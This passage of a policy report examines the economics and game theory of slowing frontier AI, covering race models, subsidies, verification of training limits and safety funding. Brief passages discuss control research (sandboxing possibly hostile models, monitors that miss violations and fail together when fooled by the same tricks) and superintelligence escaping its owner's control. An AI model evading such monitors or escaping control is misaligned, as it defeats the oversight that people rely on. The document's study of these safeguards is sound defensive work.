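| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so the case for accepting large risks depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

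These cut-offs compare adopting AI with never adopting it, but the model can also be used to estimate the harm from a delay. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers unchanged, postponing 10% growth by a year does as much harm as raising extinction risk by at most 0.2 percentage points. If AI would also halve death rates, the figure is about 0.6 points. So someone could accept a 25% extinction risk rather than give up AI forever and still think it worth waiting a year if that lowered the risk by one point.

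In this model, the effect of giving future generations more weight depends on whether AI extends lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves death rates. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the additional people dominate the calculation. Anyone who thinks birth rates would fall as lives got longer, or who doesn't count a larger population as a benefit in itself, has little reason to accept the 91%.

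Jones acknowledges two other limits of his model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out safety work, which could make it best to wait until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses for safety work. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

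### Paying to reduce the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much people should spend to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up roughly 4% of a year's output in response. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

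How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if future generations are ignored. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. In about a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

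Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes, and it could well be so little that the best amount to spend is zero. Discussing the paper, Lashkari praised it as bold but noted the "huge uncertainty" about the numbers behind it. The result still poses a problem for people who oppose any slowdown because of its economic cost. If a 1% risk justifies giving up several percent of output for safety research, it could also justify a delay that gave up a similar amount of growth, provided the delay reduced the risk as effectively.

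### Learning about harm before adopting

In the models so far, the world launches AI on a single date. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines a technology that spreads from one sector to another while society gradually learns how harmful it is. In its model, the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as evidence accumulates.

Their most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Waiting a year gives up one year's gains, while adopting too early can cause damage that is hard to undo and grows as the technology improves. Faster improvement increases both losses, but it adds more to the total future damage than to a single year's gains.

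In this model, companies adopt AI too quickly without government intervention because other people bear part of the harm. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors. These limits could delay its use in hospitals and power grids while allowing it in marketing. Such a policy slows the use of AI more directly than its development, so it would do little to prevent an accident inside an AI company.

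The result depends on society being able to learn about the harm before it adopts the technology widely. If people discover the harm mainly through use, slower adoption also slows learning. The economist Joshua Gans challenges the policy conclusion, arguing that making companies pay for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability works well when a chatbot gives bad legal advice, because someone can sue, but poorly when a catastrophe bankrupts the company responsible or leaves nobody to bring a claim.

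### When faster growth could make the world safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote an essay making the military case for racing, argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Jones notes that Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell developed this idea in 2024, suggesting that it may be best to speed up growth to get through the dangerous period sooner.

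Faster growth reduces the total risk of extinction only if it raises the yearly risk by a smaller factor than it shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the period lasts 100 years and each year carries a 0.2% chance of extinction, for a total risk of about 18%. Growing twice as fast shortens the period to 50 years. The total risk then falls to 14% if the yearly risk rises to 0.3%, stays at 18% if the yearly risk doubles to 0.4%, and rises to 26% if it triples to 0.6%.

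The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that come from spending time in a vulnerable state, such as living with nuclear weapons, and weakest for dangers that come from the inventions themselves. If each new generation of AI carries its own risk, building the generations faster doesn't remove any of that risk and leaves less time to make each one safe. Most of the dangers in the safety case for slowing down are of this second kind.

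The model also assumes that richer societies will spend their extra wealth on safety. A competing company has little reason to do so when the rest of the world would bear most of the damage. Research on controlling AI may also take time that extra money can't fully replace. The argument may still hold for general economic growth. Someone could accept it and want faster progress in medicine, clean energy and defences against pandemics, but slower progress in frontier AI.

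## What game theory says about races and safety

Several companies and at least two governments each set their own pace of AI research, and each has to guess what the others will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows how careful developers can end up in a race that none of them wants, even if everyone would gain from a slower pace.

### Two developers and one prize

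Suppose developers A and B are competing to build a powerful AI system, and each can work carefully or fast. The risk of a catastrophe that hits both is 5% if both work carefully and 25% if at least one works fast. If only one works fast, it wins the race, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −D, so D measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with winning.

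| A's choice | B's choice | A's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05D = 0.475 − 0.05D |
| Fast | Careful | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25D = 0.75 − 0.25D |
| Careful | Fast | 0.75 × 0 − 0.25D = −0.25D |
| Fast | Fast | 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25D = 0.375 − 0.25D |

If B works fast, A does better by working fast too, whatever D is. B has already raised the risk to 25%, so A's caution would not reduce it and would leave A with no chance of winning. If B is careful, A gains from working fast only if 0.75 − 0.25D is more than 0.475 − 0.05D, which is true when D is below 1.375.

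When D is below 1.375, then, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If D is 1, both race and each expects a payoff of 0.125, although each could expect 0.425 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each developer would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

When D is above 1.375, each side does best by matching what the other does. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, and it can settle with both sides careful or both fast. If D is 2, A expects 0.375 when both are careful and only 0.25 from racing alone, so it has no reason to race if it is sure B will be careful. The risk for A is being the only careful one, which is worth −0.5. A does better being careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above 0.375/(0.1 + 0.2D). That threshold is 75% when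 D is 2, 34% when D is 5 and 18% when D is 10.

In an assurance game, it can therefore be enough for each side to verify that the other is holding back. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, cheating must also carry a penalty. Here, a guaranteed penalty of more than 0.375 for working fast would make working carefully the better choice at any value of D.

D, the loss from a catastrophe, depends on who is deciding. A company can lose no more than it owns, so its D could be below the 1.375 threshold even if the public's D is enormous, though its executives may also consider the risk to their own lives. If public money doubles the value of winning, the threshold doubles to 2.75 in the original units. A developer with a D of 2 would then race whatever its rival does, whereas before it would have been careful if its rival was.

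The example also assumes that a second fast developer adds no risk. Suppose instead that each one adds 20 percentage points, so two bring the risk to 45%. Above 1.375, careful is then the best response even to a fast rival, and a worried developer should hold back alone. Much of the disagreement about whether one company should slow down by itself stems from different assumptions about how much risk a second fast developer adds.

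### Which game governments are playing

Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption but argue that it is a reason not to race. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. That danger, along with the risks of pre-emptive attack and abuse of power at home, raises D, so they conclude that the two governments are in a trust dilemma.

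In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to swap these last two payoffs.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

In a second example, closer to how officials might think, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China builds it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead. But if inspections brought the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government would stop, so verification would have to be good but not perfect.

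This reasoning works only if each government believes in the danger and believes that the other does too. When Pete Hegseth says that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, he sounds like a player with a low D, and Beijing could reasonably expect him to race whatever China did. The payoffs also change if, as Arbel and Tokson argue, leads in AI are short and bring only modest advantages. Both the prize and the danger are then smaller, and D may no longer be above the threshold.

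Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A 2025 RAND paper, by contrast, is titled *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*. A chief executive's offer to slow down if everyone else does is consistent with an assurance game, but it doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would also like its rivals to slow down.

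Trust gets harder with more players. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all are careful is 66% with four rivals and 39% with nine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of those could afford to train a frontier model today, so the number of relevant players is much smaller.

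### Rivals, enmity and information

Real developers can choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

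A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, which corresponds to a D of 0 in the two-developer example. An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a D of 1. In this model, reducing a team's enmity toward its rival is therefore equivalent to increasing its fear of a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

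The table applies the paper's formulas to a race where µ is 2, so the largest possible gap in ability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
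| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and so, more surprisingly, does more information about the teams' abilities. When abilities are public, the leader knows exactly how much caution it can take without losing the race, and it sets its safety level at its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.5, it takes half the possible precautions if enmity is 1 and all of them if enmity is 0.5. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead leaves room for safety, but friendlier relations would also leave room for it.

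There are exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When µ, which measures how much ability matters, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When ability matters little and enmity is low, the race is also safer if teams know each other's ability as well as their own.

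The information result concerns what teams learn about each other's ability, whereas in an assurance game they need to know whether the others are being careful, so it should not be treated as an argument against transparency about AI. Later models also produce conflicting results. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a very hostile race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

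### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Many acceleration policies make AI's inputs cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what this does to safety. In their model, each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance. The results depend on three numbers:

- α is how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it.
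- β is how quickly performance improves with the compute spent on it.
- θ (theta) is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer uses four times as much compute for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29%, because the stronger system is harder to make safe and the extra safety work doesn't fully compensate. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute for all of them raises the risk if θ is above α/β and lowers it if θ is below.

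Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to only one of two equal developers raises the risk. A large enough subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety.

Many governments would be subsidising a developer that is already ahead. Jensen and his co-authors halve the price of compute for one of two developers, where one gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute. The safest policy depends on θ:

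- **Safety gets only a little harder, or even easier, as performance rises.** If either developer could cause a disaster, helping the leader is worse than helping the follower. A wider gap pushes the follower to cut corners.
- **Safety gets moderately harder.** Subsidising only the leader is the safest policy, because it takes some of the competitive pressure off the developer most likely to win.
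- **Safety gets much harder.** Helping the leader is still better than helping the follower, but giving no subsidy is safer than either.

Nobody has measured θ for failures that could cause a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues cite an early finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which would suggest that θ is low. If UK AISI's directors are right to worry that current safety techniques may not work on stronger systems, θ is high, and subsidies for frontier AI make it more dangerous no matter who receives them.

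The result for a very large subsidy, the most attractive one for anyone who wants a single well-funded national project, assumes that developers want performance only to beat a rival. A real company earns more from a better model even without competitors, and a government may want a stronger model for its own sake, so the winner might never turn to safety. The subsidy would also have to drive China out of the race. Federal AI funding is so small compared with private investment that even doubling it would be much closer to the small subsidy.

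A government can also increase the risk of disaster by funding the company most worried about safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve lowers the risk, provided the two developers disagree enough. When they disagree only somewhat, the same subsidy often raises the risk, because the less worried rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and his co-authors checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them, and their model assumes that developers choose once, with full knowledge of each other.

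### When rules help and when they get in the way

A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which everyone is careful, but some races don't need one. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones move *s* times as fast but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. When the race is short and the prize is huge, there are three zones. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, they are:

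- **Risk below 33%.** The developers as a group do better by being unsafe, because they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast and keep it more than two-thirds of the time. A safety rule makes them worse off.
- **Risk between 33% and 78%.** All would do better if all were safe, but the unsafe ones win and the others copy them. A rule helps here.
- **Risk above 78%.** Setbacks are so common that developers choose safety without a rule.

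The general boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). With more than two teams, the middle zone grows and the top one disappears, so rules help in more cases. When the prize is distant, developers care more about steady income and can be too cautious, so close monitoring may do harm.

A 33% risk of disaster is not acceptable for a technology that could kill people outside the race. The figure is so high because an unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses only what it has gained. Han and colleagues also test a version in which the racers share the damage, and the result for the short race is the same, but they don't count harm to anyone else. The zones make sense for products that might fail and ruin their makers, but the bottom zone would be much smaller for a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

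Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a rule that directly limits the speed of AI research. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the share of compute that all three use for research at the level best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%.

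Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't measure how dangerous the real race is, but it is more useful for comparing policies. If every company must devote 25% of its compute to safety, up from 5%, but keeps racing, the risk falls only to 53.6%. If one company adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only partway and most of the benefit disappears. The White House accord sets no speed limit, so it doesn't slow any company down in the model.

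The common rule is also much stricter than it sounds. By Gan's formula, a company would have to cut research from half of its compute to about 0.06% to take 69 months, which is close to a pause. Halving the research share adds only about four months, because the stock of compute doubles every six months and a slower company has more of it at each later stage.

Gan's oddest result is that if every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the joint pace. This contrasts with the worry that leaks make both sides faster, because leaks speed up the follower but also give the leader less reason to hurry. Gan accepts that real companies publish late, keep some work secret and have foreign rivals who would read whatever they published.

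### How people behave in an experimental race

Researchers have barely tested these models on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a technology company racing against one other person. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got 100 points, worth £2, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

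Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group is hard to compare with the others because the researchers added it later and recruited it from a different mix of countries.

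Racing at 90% made some sense. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a player could expect 59 points by always choosing Safe too, and 12 by always choosing Unsafe. But choosing Unsafe just once was enough to win, carried only a 10% risk and was worth 99 points on average. Each player therefore had a reason to be slightly less safe than the other, which is how Armstrong and his co-authors think a race to the bottom could develop.

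The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it next. This fits an assurance game, in which people go fast when their rivals do, though the researchers found the pattern only after their predictions had failed and say it doesn't establish cause. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices when both players had just chosen Safe, and even that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

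Nobody in the experiment could cause a catastrophe for anyone else, so it didn't test the shared danger at the centre of the AI debate. Every player had a rival, so it can't show how much rivalry itself makes people take risks. The players also couldn't make agreements or inspect each other. Older experiments on contests found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything, but few of those contests resembled a technology race. Fernández Domingos and Han say that direct evidence "remains limited". The formal models have even less evidence to support them, since their numbers are assumed, not drawn from records of how AI companies or governments have behaved.

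## Public money for research into slowing or stopping AI

Game theory suggests that rivals who fear a catastrophe enough may hold back if each can check that the others are doing the same. For AI, nobody can yet check this without intrusive inspections. Governments could fund the missing research whether or not they ever decide to slow anything down. They have four kinds of work to choose from:

- alignment and oversight, which aim to make models behave as intended and contain those that don't
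- measurement of what models can do and how far they have automated AI research
- verification of limits on training
- chips that can run a finished model but can't train a new one

### The request in the July letter

In the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier", quoted by Fortune (2026), employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately control the pace of progress. Technical tools would include devices that show how a data centre is using its chips. Governance tools would include agreements on how to respond to what the devices show, and agencies to carry out those agreements. The employees asked the US government to support international work on both kinds of tools.

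The Institute for Progress (IFP) complains that the statement offers no specific evidence for its claims and that its request could cover many different policies. IFP suggests a narrower meaning for "pacing", in which governments and companies would agree in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff into safety work, serving customers or building applications.

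IFP's version of pacing is harder to verify than a pause. An inspector checking a pause only needs to know that a data centre isn't training a new model. An inspector checking pacing must also tell permitted work from forbidden work, without seeing trade secrets. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

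### Alignment and oversight

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides this research into two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

Researchers who work on stopping dangerous actions assume that a model may be hostile. They restrict its permissions, run it on isolated computers and use monitors to read what it does. They then have people or other models attack these defences, and repair whatever fails. How failures combine is still an open problem. If two monitors each missed 19% of violations, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in UK AISI's test, together they would miss only 3.6% if their misses were independent, but a second monitor fooled by the same tricks as the first would catch nothing extra.

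To build AI systems that don't try to do harm, researchers work mostly on training. They look for rewards that are harder to game, ways to read a model's internal workings, and designs for systems with no goals of their own. One of the first projects to win a British grant was "Scientist AI", from the nonprofit LawZero, which wants to build a system that predicts and explains but doesn't act.

This work affects how much safety a slowdown would produce, though none of it slows AI down. If the work goes well enough, a slowdown could be shorter or unnecessary.

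### Measuring models and the automation of research

A government that plans to slow AI at some threshold has to know when companies are approaching it. Testers give models tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time, and record the longest tasks the models complete reliably. IFP says that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every seven months in software engineering and every five in hacking. Over two years, doubling every seven months means 11-fold growth, while doubling every five months means 28-fold growth, so a small error in the measured rate can cause a government to badly misjudge how much time it has.

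The automation of AI research is harder to measure because the companies hold most of the records. IFP wants them to publish how often people review the AI's work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. These figures could help resolve a disagreement about whether progress has already accelerated. Anthropic's tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

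Testers need access as well as money. According to IFP, neither California's AI safety law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. IFP wants Congress to mandate reports of such incidents but would let companies decide what to publish about research automation. A company that feared a slowdown would then have a reason to withhold the figures most likely to trigger one.

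### Checking a limit on training

Verification starts with finding the chips, because even perfect inspections of declared data centres would not reveal a hidden one. Manufacturers could keep a registry of each advanced chip's serial number and buyer, owners could report every resale, and inspectors could visit to count the chips. IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain records to look for undeclared data centres.

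Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, write in Mint that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the other 200,000 might be enough for such a run. Better training methods would make the problem worse over time. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 200,000 chips now would need about 67,000 after a year and 7,400 after three.

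IFP describes several ways to check what declared chips are doing. The least intrusive is a meter on the data centre's power supply. During pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a regular pattern and network traffic inside the building is heavy. When a company serves customers, the load follows demand. Reinforcement learning can look like serving customers, because the model spends much of it generating attempts at tasks. It now takes up so much of American companies' compute that a meter that could detect only pre-training would miss a lot of their training.

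A chip with a secret key inside can also sign a statement about the code it is running, and anyone can check the signature. Nvidia already sells a version of this feature, called Confidential Computing, to customers who want to protect their data. Under a treaty, though, the party suspected of cheating would own the chip and could spend months in a laboratory trying to extract the key, so the hardware would need much stronger protection.

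In a spot check, a verifier re-runs a random sample of the work a data centre says it has done. If 1% of the declared tasks are false and the verifier re-runs 300, the chance of catching at least one false task is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Even honest results may not match the re-run exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the verifier must allow for small differences while still detecting false results.

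A developer could also prove how it trained a particular model. It would save copies of the model at intervals during training and publish a digital fingerprint of each one, so that it couldn't alter them later. A verifier would then repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals. A cryptographic proof could in principle show the same thing without revealing the model or its data, but today producing one takes far more computing than the training itself.

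The most speculative method is an AI inspector. Both sides would jointly choose an AI system, let it read confidential records, allow it to report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. They would have to be sure that nobody could fool it or use it to smuggle out secrets.

IFP says that none of these technologies is mature and that most of the promising ones are not yet working prototypes. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

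| Method | State in late 2026 | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Legal enforcement inside one country | Probably workable without new technology | That foreign rivals will accept the same limit |
| Large-scale inspections, or shutting data centres down | Possible now, but intrusive | That rival states will let inspectors in |
| Satellites, spying and supply-chain records | Agencies have the tools, but must point them at chips | That they would find a hidden fleet large enough to matter |
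| Power and network meters | Experimental | That operators can't disguise training as customer use |
| Signed statements from chips | On sale for data protection, too weak for a treaty | That an owner with a laboratory can't forge them |
| Spot checks and proofs of training | Experimental | That they work at frontier scale and keep secrets safe |
| AI inspectors | Mostly an idea | That both sides can trust the same system |

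A demonstration with cooperative participants would prove little, since a real cheat might have a state's money and engineers. Repeated attempts to cheat by skilled teams would be better evidence, but many would be needed. If 20 attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If 100 all failed, the limit would fall to about 3%.

### Chips that can't train frontier models

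A chip running a finished model mostly has to read the numbers that define it. A chip training a model must also change those numbers, store intermediate results to work out each change, and share the changes quickly with thousands of other chips. An engineer can make a chip impractical for training by leaving out some of these abilities.

The Berkeley professors describe a strict design in which the circuits permanently contain both the architecture and the weights of an approved model. The owner can run that model quickly but can't change it into a different one. Chips built for one model already exist, but they have limited commercial appeal because new models replace old ones quickly. A long halt to frontier training would remove that drawback, and the professors' plan for such a halt depends on chip factories switching to these designs.

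If researchers found a dangerous flaw in an approved model whose numbers are fixed in the chip, owners might have to replace the hardware. Designers could leave a small part of the model adjustable, but someone might exploit that part to cheat. A less restrictive design would keep ordinary memory and slow the links between chips. Customers could then change models, but a determined government might still be able to train a model by using a very large number of chips.

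Whether training large models on restricted chips would be practical depends on how inefficient the training becomes. If restricted chips trained at 1% of normal efficiency, a job for 200,000 ordinary chips would take 20 million restricted ones. At 20% efficiency it would take a million, which a large country might be able to assemble. Public money could pay for teams to try to train models on restricted chips and publish what it took.

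These chips wouldn't replace verification for many years. Ordinary chips already in use can still train models, so the professors want a thorough census and a gradual phase-out, with close monitoring of factories. Restricted chips also wouldn't stop all AI research. A fixed model can still write code and propose better training methods, which developers could use if the limits ended.

### Who pays now

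CAISI, the American testing centre, received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ reports that this money is part of at least $55 million that Congress set aside for AI research at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

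Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press reports an eightfold funding gap. Together, these figures imply a British budget of roughly $60–80 million a year. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research.

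UK AISI also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund that awarded more than £27 million to some 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Companies supplied part of the money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so fewer than 8% succeeded. This suggests the fund could have spent more, though it doesn't prove that the rejected proposals were good.

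In February 2026 the British government promised a second round for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, contributes to the fund. In 2024 ARIA launched its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave.

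Private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, about 11,000 times CAISSI's annual budget. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance between spending on capabilities and spending on safety, because some of the investment went to companies that only build applications, and the large developers fund their own safety research. But the American government spends far more on using AI than on testing it. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes federal commitments to AI for science worth 500 times CAISSI's annual budget. The administration has also asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

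CAISI's budget may grow. A House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because he couldn't yet say what the centre would need. NIST has requested an extra $17 million for AI in 2027, partly to expand the centre's work. Congress had not settled next year's science budgets by November, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

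### What the Institute for Progress would build

IFP wants CAISSI to have at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per employee, but the money would also have to cover computing and outside contracts. The centre would station employees inside AI companies, advise senior officials directly and pay for priority safety work. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the centre needs money to recruit experts who could easily earn more in industry.

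IFP proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to develop verification. It would decide what the world needs to be able to check and by when, then fund teams to build the tools. Hardware is a large obstacle, since one rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would set up shared test sites, partly with equipment donated by companies, and later coordinate a pilot data centre where outsiders could verify all the work.

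IFP's most useful proposal may be a contest that would put verification tools through the repeated attacks they need. Each team would run a small cluster of real AI chips and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught and to teams that proved another had cheated. But each cluster would draw less than a megawatt, so success wouldn't prove that the tools work in a data centre a thousand times larger.

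American tests alone won't convince China, which has no reason to trust a device that American agencies helped to design unless its own engineers can take it apart. IFP suggests using the official dialogue between the two countries to prepare verification measures, but it also wants tighter chip controls and much more American spying on Chinese AI companies. Spying could help find hidden data centres, but it could also make Chinese officials suspect that any monitoring device is there to collect secrets.

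### Why governments might have to pay

Companies underinvest in research when the benefits go mostly to others. Suppose a verification device costs $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five companies. Its total value would be $100 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $30 million. A tool for coordinating a slowdown is also worth little to one company acting alone.

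The five could share the cost, and the Alignment Project shows that competitors will contribute to a common fund. But public money makes a bigger difference for some kinds of research than others. Companies already profit from models that follow instructions, so they have reason to fund a good deal of alignment work. They also want to know what their own models can do, but have less interest in publishing bad news. Verification has little commercial value, and IFP thinks it is too far from the market for industry to develop alone.

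The timing of research funding matters too, because governments are unlikely to sign an agreement they can't check. In 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the American military's Project Vela began work on detecting nuclear explosions. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from abroad. If AI follows that pattern, the verification tools available when negotiations begin will help determine which limits governments can agree on.

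Starting early also gives the field time to grow. With barely 50 specialists to hire, a sudden billion dollars would mostly raise their salaries. If their number doubled every year, it would reach 400 in three years.

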